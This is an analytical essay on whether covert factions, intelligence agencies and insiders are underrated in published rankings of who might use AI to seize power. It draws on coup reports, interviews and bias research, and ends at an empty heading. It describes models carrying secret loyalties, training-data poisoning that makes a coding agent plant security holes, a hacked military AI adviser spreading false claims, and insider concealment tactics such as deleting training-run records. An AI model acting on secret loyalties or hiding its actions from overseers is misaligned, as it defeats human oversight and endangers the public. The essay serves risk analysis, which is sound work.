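# Are hidden actors underrated in rankings of who might use AI to seize power?

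## What published rankings say about hidden actors

AI-enabled power concentration means that one person or a small group gains far more power over others by controlling advanced AI. Some routes to it are legal. For example, a company might grow so rich from AI that a government comes to depend on its taxes. An AI-enabled coup is an illegal route, in which a small group relies on advanced AI to seize state power. People fear both because rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom could refuse, and a ruler who can replace them with machines no longer has to win them over. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar uses the wider term only for the extreme case, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Under that definition, a coup is only one step towards power concentration,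 since no single government makes all of those decisions today.

Anyone trying to prevent an AI-enabled seizure of power has to decide whom to watch. That requires a threat ranking, which orders actors, or classes of actors, by how likely or how dangerous their attempt would be. It can draw on means (what an actor could do), motive (what it wants) and opportunity (whether circumstances let it act). Published rankings tend to put AI company chiefs, heads of state and generals at or near the top. Outsiders also know more about these people than about almost anyone else in the field, so it is fair to ask whether they rank high because they are dangerous or because analysts can see them. If visibility is the reason, the rankings may underrate low-visibility actors, meaning those whose existence, means or motive outsiders cannot readily observe.

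### Hidden existence, hidden means, hidden motive

Sometimes outsiders don't know that an actor exists. The typical case is a covert faction, a group inside an institution that secretly coordinates to pursue its own ends. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a hypothetical example in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research institute Forethought. Tension with a foreign adversary is rising, and some high-ranking officials decide that the civilian government will ruin national security. Among them are the few officers with clearance to use the most advanced AI hacking tools. They break into the AI adviser on which most of the military relies and make it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. They then take the key government buildings without serious opposition from the armed forces. The officers' names, ranks and offices are known in this scenario, but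 the group's existence is secret until it acts.

Well-known actors can still have hidden means. The public knows that the large intelligence agencies exist and roughly what they do, but the agencies classify their best capabilities. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists "zero-day" exploits among the tools of state attackers. These attack software flaws that the software's maker has not discovered. Outsiders can't count them, because a flaw stops being a zero-day once it is on a public list. In the paper's opening scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence operatives study how an American AI company filters its training data, then flood public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the filter. The examples teach a popular coding agent to write subtle security holes, and the company's researchers find out nine months later.

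An actor can also be hidden when the person and his powers are well known but his intention is not. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who, during a confrontation with a rival power, publicly argues that the army's new robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. In a crisis, the argument sounds reasonable. A president might make it because he wants a clear chain of command or because he wants an army that will never refuse an illegal order, and an observer who has only the speech to go on cannot tell which.

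Hidden motives and hidden means can occur in the same case. An insider, someone who uses authorised access to an organisation for a purpose it has not approved, has to hide a motive. If the insider is a spy, there is also an agency behind the spy that hides its means.

### Why the coup report puts leaders first

Davidson and colleagues write that an AI-enabled coup is most likely to come from the leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials. They give no probabilities and do not rank the three groups. They base their view on what changes once AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, hacking and political strategy.

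A general who orders troops against a legislature today can't be sure they will obey, but machines will obey whomever their designers chose, and a head of state has the standing to insist on being that person. An AI system can also have a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition that someone deliberately created to serve one actor's interests. Davidson and colleagues think a chief executive is in the best position to create one, because once AI does a company's research, no human employee would have to see the order. Whoever runs a project can also give a small group exclusive access to its strongest systems and cite security or productivity as the reason.

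In each of these arguments, the danger comes from authority. A leader can give the order, approve the budget and replace the employee who would have noticed. That is a good reason to think the usual ranking is right. It also makes bias harder to detect, because high office makes a person conspicuous as well as dangerous. If authority matters as much as Davidson and colleagues think, an unbiased analyst would put famous people at the top of the list. An analyst biased towards famous people would do the same, so the list alone can't show whether bias shaped it.

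They do not use motive in their ranking. In their first footnote they say that they "make no claims about the prevalence of actors" who would try to seize power in this way. They add that the most plausible power-seeker starts out wanting something much more moderate, and that the eventual reason could be vanity, ideology or a sincere belief that holding back would lead to catastrophe. When analysts do not use motive, a leader cannot lower his rank by hiding it, so the president with the robots ranks high whether he is a democrat or a would-be tyrant. Hidden capabilities are more of a problem, because anyone who ranks by capability will underrate an agency that conceals what it can do.

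The report mentions low-visibility actors, but mostly in passing. Davidson and colleagues allow that a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might plant a secret loyalty. In footnote 29, they judge it likely that major foreign adversaries will have some insiders in each other's top AI projects, and say that a few such people could accomplish a lot with the support of a state's hackers and researchers. This is a strong claim to leave in a footnote. If it is correct, some low-visibility actors will have a foothold in the places where the report locates the greatest danger, yet the report does not list them among the most likely culprits.

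Davidson and colleagues describe a great deal of secrecy, but nearly all of it involves people who are already well known. In discussing security inside AI projects, they name insiders as the most significant threat, "especially senior executives", who may hold or demand permissions that nobody else could get. Their scenario of a secret military build-up also centres on prominent people. Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so somebody notices. Automated design and manufacture would remove that check. The people they imagine taking advantage of this are a head of state or senior military official who abuses procurement to build a personal guard, and an executive whose company dominates industry.

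### Davidson's 10%

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 conversation with Filan, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, though he called the figure "very made up". His estimate for a takeover by AI systems themselves was about the same.

Davidson reached this figure by starting with conditions he thought fairly likely. He expected that a very small number of companies would develop superintelligent AI, and that either they or a government that took control would hold power over it. He also thought that company chiefs face few effective checks and would want somewhat more influence than they have. As an example, he said that Elon Musk was altering the instructions of Grok, his AI company's chatbot, so that it would promote political views Musk liked. Davidson doubted the remaining steps. An executive would have to do something egregious,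 such as planting a secret loyalty, before the world had put safeguards in place, and the plan would have to work technically. He suggested 40% for each of two such steps, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and he treated the result as being in the region of 10%.

While explaining this, Davidson wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the executive branch and perhaps the two chances should be added. If each route had a 16% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. Davidson did not do this calculation, and it is only as reliable as its inputs, but an estimate that can nearly triple when the routes are counted differently is imprecise. His estimate also omits every route except those two, including a faction in an intelligence agency, a group of engineers and the generals the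 report had named, so the 10% does not show that hidden actors pose little risk.

The interview also contains a serious argument that visible leaders deserve their place in the rankings. A president can gather power openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step, so there is never a moment when he is caught. A company has to keep its actions hidden for years. Someone might run a new test on a stored copy of the model five years later or go through the training records, or a colleague might have better tools than the plotters expected. Even a perfectly concealed loyalty in a general-purpose model would still have to get into hundreds of specialised military systems, past contractors and security staff who are already looking for Chinese spies. Davidson was talking about company leaders, but the argument applies more strongly to a covert faction of engineers, who face the same obstacles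 and cannot order anyone to lock away the model or delete the records.

Filan then asked about technical staff. Davidson thought the best placed were those who shape a model's character and goals in the last stages of training. They would ideally collude with the team that tests for hidden goals, although access to that team's code might be enough. Both men said they knew little about how the companies organise this work. Davidson identified which insiders mattered but gave them no separate probability.

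### Rankings with states at the top

Banerjee and Aarne rank the actors differently. They judge nation-states the most likely attackers because of their incentives, their budgets and their record of sabotaging nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They call insiders "moderately likely", since access and knowledge of the system help them but the threat of prosecution deters them. They place misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals that their developers did not intend, next and terrorist organisations last. They leave out ordinary criminals because ransomware pays better.

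But Banerjee and Aarne ask who will tamper with AI systems. Tampering ranges from making a rival's model slightly less capable to planting a secret loyalty in it, and most of it has nothing to do with taking over a country. For example, a government might train an enemy's drones to miss in order to win a war. Quoting Banerjee and Aarne against Davidson and colleagues would be a mistake, because they assessed different risks.

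Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for scrutiny because senior people can override security controls, pass off unusual access as company business and influence internal reviews of their own conduct. They also discuss junior researchers and engineers, who handle training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) "without the organizational visibility that accompanies executive actions". Their ranking comes closer than any other to treating low visibility as a danger in itself, but they do not say how far it should move junior staff up the list.

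The other passage is about the overlap between insiders and nation-states, which occurs whenever a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee. Whoever compiles a ranking has to decide where that employee belongs. Counting the employee under "nation-state" instead of "insider" gives a visible country a slightly higher rank because of a hidden person. Some rankings may therefore already have intelligence agencies at the top, under the names of their governments.

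The plainest ranking comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2026. The essay lists "in order of severity" those who might use AI to wield or seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, as an autocratic government with strong AI and a working surveillance state. Democracies competitive in AI come second, followed by non-democratic countries that host large datacentres, and then AI companies.

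Amodei argues that companies rank below governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least "exceedingly suspicious". He admits that assessing his own industry is awkward, which is a reason to discount the ranking somewhat. But his argument agrees with Davidson's point that companies, unlike presidents, have to hide.

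Amodei's criteria are access to AI, political power at the outset, and a history of repression. An outsider can check all of them, at least roughly. The last one lowers the ranking of hidden actors, because a faction that has never held power has no history of repression to count against it. Unlike the Forethought report's ranking, Amodei's depends partly on visible evidence about an actor's character. He mentions intelligence services only in his entry on democracies. He writes that safeguards normally stop the military and intelligence apparatus from turning on its own population, but that AI tools that need very few operators might get around them. He does not say whether an elected leader, the head of an agency or a few officers acting together would use the tools this way.

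In a later post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (20 May 2026), Banerjee again puts AI company leadership at the top, this time alongside state actors. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems and bypass monitoring, and their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over. He includes state actors because he expects several to have covert access to the leading companies by the time AI automates AI research. He therefore worries as much about a hidden actor, a foreign intelligence service with people inside a company, as about the company's leaders, who are the most visible actors. He gives the wider pool of technical staff lower priority.

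Other writers name possible actors without ranking them. Hadshar mentions AI company leaders, foreign adversaries and parts of the government or military. She also reports that the experts she and her colleagues consulted disagree about which mechanism of power concentration matters most. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists an adversary state, a company executive "or another powerful actor" as possible beneficiaries, and the last category could include almost anyone, hidden or not.

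| Source | Question asked | Actors named | Order | Evidence used | Treatment of hidden actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Who is most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup? | AI project leaders, heads of state, military officials | These above all others, with no order among them | Arguments from authority and access, coup history, invented scenarios | A covert group of officers in one scenario; foreign insiders in a footnote |
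| Filan (interview with Davidson) | How likely is such a coup in the United States? | Company leaders, the executive branch | Considerations on both sides | Rough personal estimate | Picks out well-placed technical teams but gives them no probability |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Who will tamper with AI systems? | Nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI, terrorists | States first; insiders and terrorists both "moderately likely" | Incentives, resources, past sabotage, corporate scandals | Notes that junior staff are less visible than executives |
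| Amodei | Who might use AI to wield or seize power, at home or abroad? | Governments and AI companies | Chinese Communist Party, competitive democracies, non-democracies with large datacentres, AI companies | Access to AI, political power, history of repression | Mentions intelligence services within the entry for democracies |
| Banerjee (May 2026) | Who might plant a secret loyalty? | Company leadership, state actors, technical staff | Leadership and states above other staff | Access, cover, ability to bypass monitoring | Expects states to have covert access to AI companies |
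| Hadshar | How could AI concentrate power? | Company leaders, foreign adversaries, parts of government or military | None | Economic and political argument, expert views | Warns that power-seekers may deliberately obscure events |

### How the question changes the order

Banerjee's two lists show most clearly how a ranking depends on the question, because they come from the same writer in the same year. When he and Aarne asked who would tamper with AI, they ranked states first and considered insiders, including executives, only moderately likely. When he asked who might install a secret loyalty, with power concentration and coups in mind, he ranked company leadership alongside states. He could have made both lists without changing his mind about anyone, since sabotage suits a foreign rival, while an AI that secretly serves one person suits someone who wants to rule. Amodei's ranking also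 depends partly on his question. He counts the domination of other countries and the repression of a government's own citizens, so a large autocracy can top his list without anyone attempting a coup.

There is a further ambiguity in what a rank measures. One can write the danger from an actor as a product:

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × harm if it succeeds

Davidson and colleagues focus on the chance of success and say little about P(attempt). Banerjee and Aarne mostly estimate P(attempt), which is why they label both terrorists and insiders "moderately likely", though they add that terrorists are less likely than states to succeed. An actor can rank high on one factor and low on another, so two analysts who agree on every factor could still publish different lists if they rank by different factors.

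A ranking also depends on whether it compares individuals or classes of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive has a 2% chance of attempting a takeover and that each of 1,000 engineers has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The chief executive is 200 times as likely to try as any given engineer, but the chance that at least one engineer tries is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, if they decide independently. The engineers as a class therefore rank above the chief executive for attempts, though their chance of success would be much smaller, which might reverse the order again. Because there are few visible leaders and many hidden candidates, a list of named offices will tend to favour the leaders, while a list of classes will not.

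### An untested claim

No published study appears to have tested whether hidden actors rank too low, and nobody seems to have argued at length that they do. The closest statements are the remark about junior staff in Banerjee and Aarne and the footnote on foreign insiders in Davidson and colleagues. In his October 2025 post *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee describes the risk from secretly loyal AI systems as "underrated", but that is a claim about a technique, which a famous chief executive could use as well as an unknown engineer could.

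The usual order has not been tested either. Part of its apparent support comes from people who work together or read one another's work. Banerjee says that his October post draws heavily on the Forethought report, and he thanks Davidson and Hadshar for comments. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and is also one of the report's three authors. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Amodei, who declares no such reliance on the report, put AI companies last.

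Evidence about motive is even thinner. When Banerjee and Aarne describe what a chief executive could do with a subverted AI, they cite a scenario, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. It explicitly assumes a power-hungry chief executive who decides to take over when the chance comes, and leaves readers to judge how dubious that assumption is. It also assumes that one company has a commanding lead. The scenario can illustrate how such a person might proceed, but it gives no reason to think that such people are more common among chief executives than among intelligence officers or engineers.

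## Why well-known actors come to mind first

Analysts have to list people before they can score them. They will probably draw the list from memory, news coverage and earlier reports, all of which contain far more about presidents and chief executives than about deputy directors or training engineers.

A gap in the list is hard to repair later, because scoring only compares the actors already on it. If an analyst forgets about factions inside a signals intelligence agency, those factions get no score, however carefully she weighs everyone else's access, money and motives. If she then divides the total risk into percentages, their share goes to the listed actors, who look more dangerous than they would on a fuller list. An entry for "other actors" can allow for this, but only if she gives it enough probability.

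Psychologists have studied tasks like this since the 1970s. Their experiments used lists of celebrities, car faults and patients' symptoms, so applying the results to AI threat rankings is an inference.

### Famous names seem more numerous

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall. But when examples are memorable for some other reason, such as fame, people can overestimate how likely something is. This error is called availability bias.

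To test this, Tversky and Kahneman recorded four lists of 39 names and played them at one name every two seconds. Two of the lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Some listeners wrote down all the names they could remember. Their lists contained an average of 12.3 famous names out of a possible 19, but only 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

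The groups differed by only one name, so those answers don't show how large the error was. Lewandowsky and Smith (1983), in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances*, measured it by asking for percentages. They showed students 40 names of famous men and 30 women's names from the telephone directory. Men made up 57% of the list, and the students' average estimate was 64%. Warning students in advance that they would have to estimate the proportions made little difference (63%, against 66% without the warning). Repetition had more effect. When the list had equal numbers of men and women, students judged the obscure group to be larger, by 53% to 47%, only after seeing each obscure name five times. In the news, repetition adds to the effect of fame, because the famous names are also the ones readers see repeatedly.

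The size of the effect is uncertain. Two later sets of experiments on Canadian undergraduates found standardised differences of 0.78, which is moderate to large, and only 0.14. Memory also explains only part of the effect. In their last experiment, Lewandowsky and Smith found a correlation of just 0.24 across conditions between the share of famous names a student recalled and the share she estimated.

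The wider research on availability also has a mixed record. In 2016, Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated a different experiment from Tversky and Kahneman's paper, and its roughly 2,900 participants also overestimated how often certain letters begin a word. The evidence is weaker for a related theory, that people judge by how easy recall feels, regardless of how many examples they produce. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias can fully explain 200 significant results in that theory's favour. The famous-names result does not depend on the theory, because both teams counted the names people recalled.

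Someone ranking threats knows that a chief executive is famous and might allow for it, and there is some evidence that people do this. Three experiments in *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks* found that people stop relying on ease of recall when they can see an obvious reason why something is easy to recall. For example, when they estimated how common surnames were, they allowed for the fact that a name was famous. But in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) told participants to avoid such biases when estimating the frequency of causes of death, and the participants couldn't. Correcting for one famous surname may be easier than correcting for years of uneven news coverage.

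Tversky and Kahneman's listeners had two seconds per name, while an analyst ranking threats has months and a search engine, and so should be less likely to overlook obscure actors. But the listeners had at least heard the obscure names. An analyst can't recall a faction that nobody has discovered, which should make hidden actors even easier to overlook than the names in the experiment.

### The car that won't start

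An experiment on incomplete lists is closer to the analyst's problem. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of students saw the whole tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, and was told that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

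People who saw a shortened tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, including a repeat with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table's third column adds up what people who saw the full tree assigned to the missing branches and to "all other problems".

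| Group | Branches removed | Share "all other problems" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People moved most of the missing probability to the branches they could see. Students attributed 26% of failures to the battery on the full tree and 43% on the shortened one. The order of the remaining branches did not change in any group. If the same thing happens with threat rankings, company chiefs and heads of state would both look too dangerous compared with everyone the list leaves out, but their order relative to each other would not change.

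Expertise helped the mechanics somewhat. They assigned about 41% of the probability that belonged to the missing branches to "all other problems", compared with 16% among students who saw the same shortened tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, which slightly understates this difference. But the mechanics still misplaced more than half of that probability, even though they were judging a machine they repaired for a living, and nobody has comparable experience of AI-enabled coups.

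In a second study, people given a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all. Leaving out causes can therefore lower people's estimate of the total risk as well as distort how they divide it among causes. Davidson's 10% could be too low for this reason if he or his listeners took it to cover every route to a coup.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees?*, tested three explanations for the missing probability. People might fail to think of causes that aren't in front of them (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of this kind and that ambiguity can add to it. Threat rankings have the same ambiguity wherever insiders and states overlap. Trust is more of a problem for readers,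 who may reasonably assume that experts would not leave out a major suspect.

The experiment's "correct" figures are what people said when they saw the full tree, not real statistics on broken-down cars. The results show that people's estimates are inconsistent when the list changes, but the people who saw the full tree may have overestimated how often ignition problems and mischief are to blame. Similarly, an analyst might give inconsistent estimates about hidden actors, and it might not be clear which estimate is closer to the truth.

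### Spelling out a category

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such contradictions. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description H has a degree of support, s(H), which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

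P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A description usually gains support when someone "unpacks" it, meaning that they list what it contains. If H covers two separate possibilities, H₁ and H₂, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

The list draws people's attention to possibilities they had overlooked, or had thought of but neglected. Judging each possibility separately can raise the total further.

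Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst's support is 4 for AI company chiefs, 3 for heads of state, 2 for generals and 1 for "other actors". The share for "other actors" is 1/10, or 10%. Now suppose she replaces "other actors" with intelligence agencies (1), insiders (1), covert factions (0.5) and anyone else (0.5). These add up to 3 out of a new total of 12, so their share rises to 25% even though she has learned nothing new about any of them.

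Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half of the physicians divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. A ranking that names leaders and then mentions "another powerful actor", as one position paper on secret loyalties does, resembles the first group's shorter list.

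Redelmeier and colleagues found that people overrated a specific possibility when its alternatives were vague, but not when the alternative was just as clear. Different groups of expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four average estimates added up to 164% instead of 100%. But when one group of medical students in Toronto estimated the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and another the chance that the patient would die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. Asking "how likely is this chief executive to seize power?" without saying who else might do so may therefore produce an estimate that is too high.

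The wording can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues asked another group of students about a patient with fever and headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% wanted a brain scan, compared with 32% when it mentioned several more serious conditions as well. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced auditors at large international firms judged a hypothesis more than twice as likely when it appeared as four equivalent ones. People who plan searches for missing hikers gave a higher chance that the person had left the search area if they first considered five ways this could have happened. None of these groups were intelligence analysts, but the search planners are perhaps the closest match to threat analysts, since they too have to decide how much to worry about a place where nobody is looking.

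Unpacking doesn't always raise a probability. Students gave a lower figure for death from a natural cause when the description singled out unlikely causes. An "other actors" category that listed only doomsday cults and retired colonels might likewise get a lower figure. And the 25% in the invented example is no more accurate than the 10%, because both came from the wording. The research supports the narrower complaint that a list probably favours leaders if it names three kinds of them separately and puts everyone else on one line.

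### Other reasons to name leaders

The simplest rival explanation is that leaders really are more dangerous. Tversky and Kahneman designed their famous-names experiment so that judging by fame gave the wrong answer. Among people who might seize power with AI, judging by fame may well give the right answer, because fame tends to come with the authority that Davidson and colleagues emphasise. Slovic and colleagues themselves say that ease of recall is "often" an appropriate cue.

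Another possibility is that analysts reason well from a lopsided public record. Research on causes of death gives an example of such a record. Slovic and colleagues report a year-long study of two American newspapers, which printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of deaths closely followed the deaths reported, with a correlation of about 0.70, though the researchers noted that public opinion might also shape the coverage. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, disputes the usual reading of this work and summarizes his own in the subtitle "Biased media, but unbiased minds".

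An author ranking threats can cite a chief executive's interviews, testimony to legislatures and signed essays, but has no comparable evidence about an engineer who has confided in two colleagues. If she refuses to speculate beyond the evidence, she will write mostly about leaders, even though her reasoning is sound. Warning her about availability bias would not help, because the problem lies in what she has been able to read.

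Authors may also choose suspects with remedies in mind. An author who hopes to persuade companies and governments to adopt safeguards has good reason to discuss the people those safeguards would bind. For example, a board can forbid its chief executive to change a model's training without a second signature. General limits on access would also constrain a faction that nobody has identified, but the board can't address a rule to that faction. If this is the explanation, the author may privately worry about hidden actors as much as anyone, and the mistake happens only when a reader treats her list of people to restrain as a list of the most likely culprits.

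### When hidden hands are the vivid ones

Availability can also lead people to overrate hidden actors. Slovic and colleagues mention *Jaws* and *The China Syndrome* as films that could distort people's sense of a risk, and spy thrillers might do the same for rogue intelligence officers. Discussing a remote danger can also make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence. Slovic and colleagues give the example of scientists who publicly raised the hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The scientists soon regretted it because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. Debating whether hidden actors are underrated could easily have a similar effect.

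In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA published for its analysts, Heuer (1999) warns of two habits that make conspiracy theories attractive. People tend to see central planning behind events that came from accidents, blunders or uncoordinated decisions. They also expect large events to have large causes, so a lone gunman seems too small an explanation for President Kennedy's assassination.

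Both habits mainly affect how people explain something that has already happened, whereas a threat ranking is a forecast. Where they do affect forecasts, they don't help all hidden actors equally. The CIA and China's Ministry of State Security are well known and seem large enough to cause almost any event. Three unknown engineers seem a very small cause for the fall of a government, so the habit that raises an intelligence agency in the ranking would lower the engineers. Availability should work similarly, since most people can name a spy agency but few can name the people who train a company's models. If psychology distorts the rankings, junior insiders and small factions are therefore more likely to be underrated than the big agencies are.

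Heuer argues in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* that an event seems probable if a compelling story about it comes to mind, and that American leaders deciding on Vietnam were strongly influenced by two such stories, the failure of appeasement before the Second World War and the successful intervention in Korea. A detailed scenario has the same effect because it makes the event easier to imagine. The AI Futures Project's story of a chief executive who quietly takes over the world may have raised readers' estimates of that possibility by more than its evidence warrants. Forethought's story of the officers who hack the military's AI adviser may have done the same for covert factions. Nobody has measured how much either story changed anyone's estimate, so we can't say whether the stories did more to raise estimates for chief executives or for covert factions.

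### Telling bias from sound judgement

An experiment could separate the effect of fame from the effect of power. Researchers would give threat analysts files on invented actors, describing each actor's access to AI systems, budget, allies and known aims. Half the analysts would read that the actor was a household name, and half that hardly anyone outside the organisation had heard of him, with everything else the same. The files would need to state any practical advantage of being known, such as public support, so that analysts didn't infer it from the fame. If they still ranked the famous version higher, that would be evidence of bias. If fame made no difference but more access or authority did, the usual ranking would look much more like sound judgement.

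A version of the car experiment would test whether analysts forget hidden actors. One group of analysts would divide the risk between company chiefs, heads of state, generals and "all other actors". A second group would do the same, but with the last category split into its main parts. If the second group's total for those parts was about the same as the first group's figure for "all other actors", there would be much less reason to think that analysts forget hidden actors.

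Psychologists have found that people tend to rate familiar events as more likely than unfamiliar ones to happen, and also as more likely not to happen, because they pay more attention to what they know about. Researchers could also test for this effect by asking some analysts which of two actors is more likely to attempt a takeover, and asking others which is less likely. If their judgement is sound, the two groups should choose different actors. If most analysts in both groups chose the more famous actor, they would be responding to familiarity rather than danger.

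## How actors conceal their means and motives

Famous names and short lists can mislead an analyst unintentionally, but intelligence agencies, insiders and covert factions may also mislead her on purpose. They can use denial, which means keeping true information from an observer, as when an engineer wipes a log. They can also use deception, which means leading an observer to believe something false, as when the engineer replaces the log with a false one.

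Most of what researchers know about how actors conceal their means and motives comes from wars and secret weapons programmes whose archives or staff later became available. Nobody has similar records of attempts to seize power with AI.

### From the hider's plan to the observer's mistake

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA's research office, describes how a deception travels from one side to the other. The hider begins with the things he controls, such as who enters a site, when work takes place and what his staff say. The observer watches through channels such as satellites, radio intercepts, newspapers, diplomats or spies. The hider feeds signals into those channels and hopes the observer's analysts will assemble them into the false picture he intends. For example, a photograph of ships unloading cargo suggests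 that no landing is coming soon, because a fleet about to attack would be loading.

The hider wants to change what the observer believes so that the observer acts on that belief in a way that benefits the hider. Someone planning to seize power would usually want the observer to leave them alone, for instance by skipping an audit or approving a budget without questions.

Signals meant to deceive often fail because the observer misses them, receives them garbled, misreads them or dismisses them, so the hider needs feedback. During the Second World War, the British decoded German messages, which let them see how Hitler and his staff were reacting to a false story and adjust it. An insider at an AI company might get feedback much more easily, by sitting in the meetings where colleagues discuss security.

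Daniel and Herbig found that a deception works best when it is mostly true and matches what the observer already expects. One deception expert they cite thought that 80 to 90% of the story should be true. The story must also describe something the hider appears able to do, so an actor everyone thinks is weak will struggle to bluff, though he also has less to hide. When the Allies pretended in 1943 that they were about to invade France, the Germans barely reacted because they correctly judged that Britain didn't have the forces.

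Even a leak may not expose the truth. Daniel and Herbig describe a survey of ten intelligence "windfalls", five genuine and five planted. The recipients believed all the planted ones and dismissed four of the genuine ones as too good to be true. The sample is very small, and historians are more likely to remember spectacular cases.

They conclude that deceivers nearly always gain some advantage, but warn against giving deception too much credit. Many deceptions reinforce something the target already believes, and nobody can know whether the target would have made the same mistake without being deceived.

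### Six methods and two effects

In a 1982 paper, the deception researcher Barton Whaley identified six methods of deception. Three hide the real (masking, repackaging and dazzling) and three show the false (mimicking, inventing and decoying), according to a summary by EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation. Planners usually combine the two kinds. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) advises them to choose a way to hide the true operation and then a way to display the false one.

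The wartime examples in this table come from Daniel and colleagues, who do not sort them by Whaley's scheme. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Method | What the hider does | Wartime example | What an insider at an AI company might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Keeps the real thing out of sight | Britain camouflaged targets from German weapons | Delete the record of a training run |
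| Repackaging | Makes the real thing look like something else | Germany passed off its 1941 build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise for invading Britain | Describe exclusive access to a model as a security measure |
| Dazzling | Confuses an observer who knows something is there | Germany gradually increased its jamming of British radar, then sent two warships through the Channel in February 1942 | Bury one change to a model among thousands of routine ones |
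| Mimicking | Imitates something real | German intelligence took over the Allied agents in Holland and kept up their radio contact | Work through a colleague's account |
| Inventing | Creates something that never existed | Britain planted false invasion plans on the corpse of a fictitious courier in 1943 | Make up a customer to explain heavy use of computing power |
| Decoying | Draws attention elsewhere | Britain convinced German air defences that bombers bound for Peenemünde were heading for Berlin | Report a harmless colleague to the security team |

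Daniel and Herbig sort deceptions by their effect on the target. Some deceptions increase ambiguity. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies also threatened Scandinavia, southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans. Other deceptions mislead by making one wrong answer look certain. In 1941, Stalin was so sure Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking that he explained away dozens of warnings. A US Army manual still uses this distinction, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

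Deception that creates ambiguity would make many actors look about equally dangerous, so analysts would spread their attention thinly, but they would know they were unsure. Deception that misleads would leave analysts confident in a ranking with the wrong actor at the top or a dangerous one at the bottom. Daniel and Herbig think purely misleading deceptions are rare, because prudent commanders prepare for more than one possibility. A deception meant to mislead often only confuses people.

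### Biopreparat, 1973–1992

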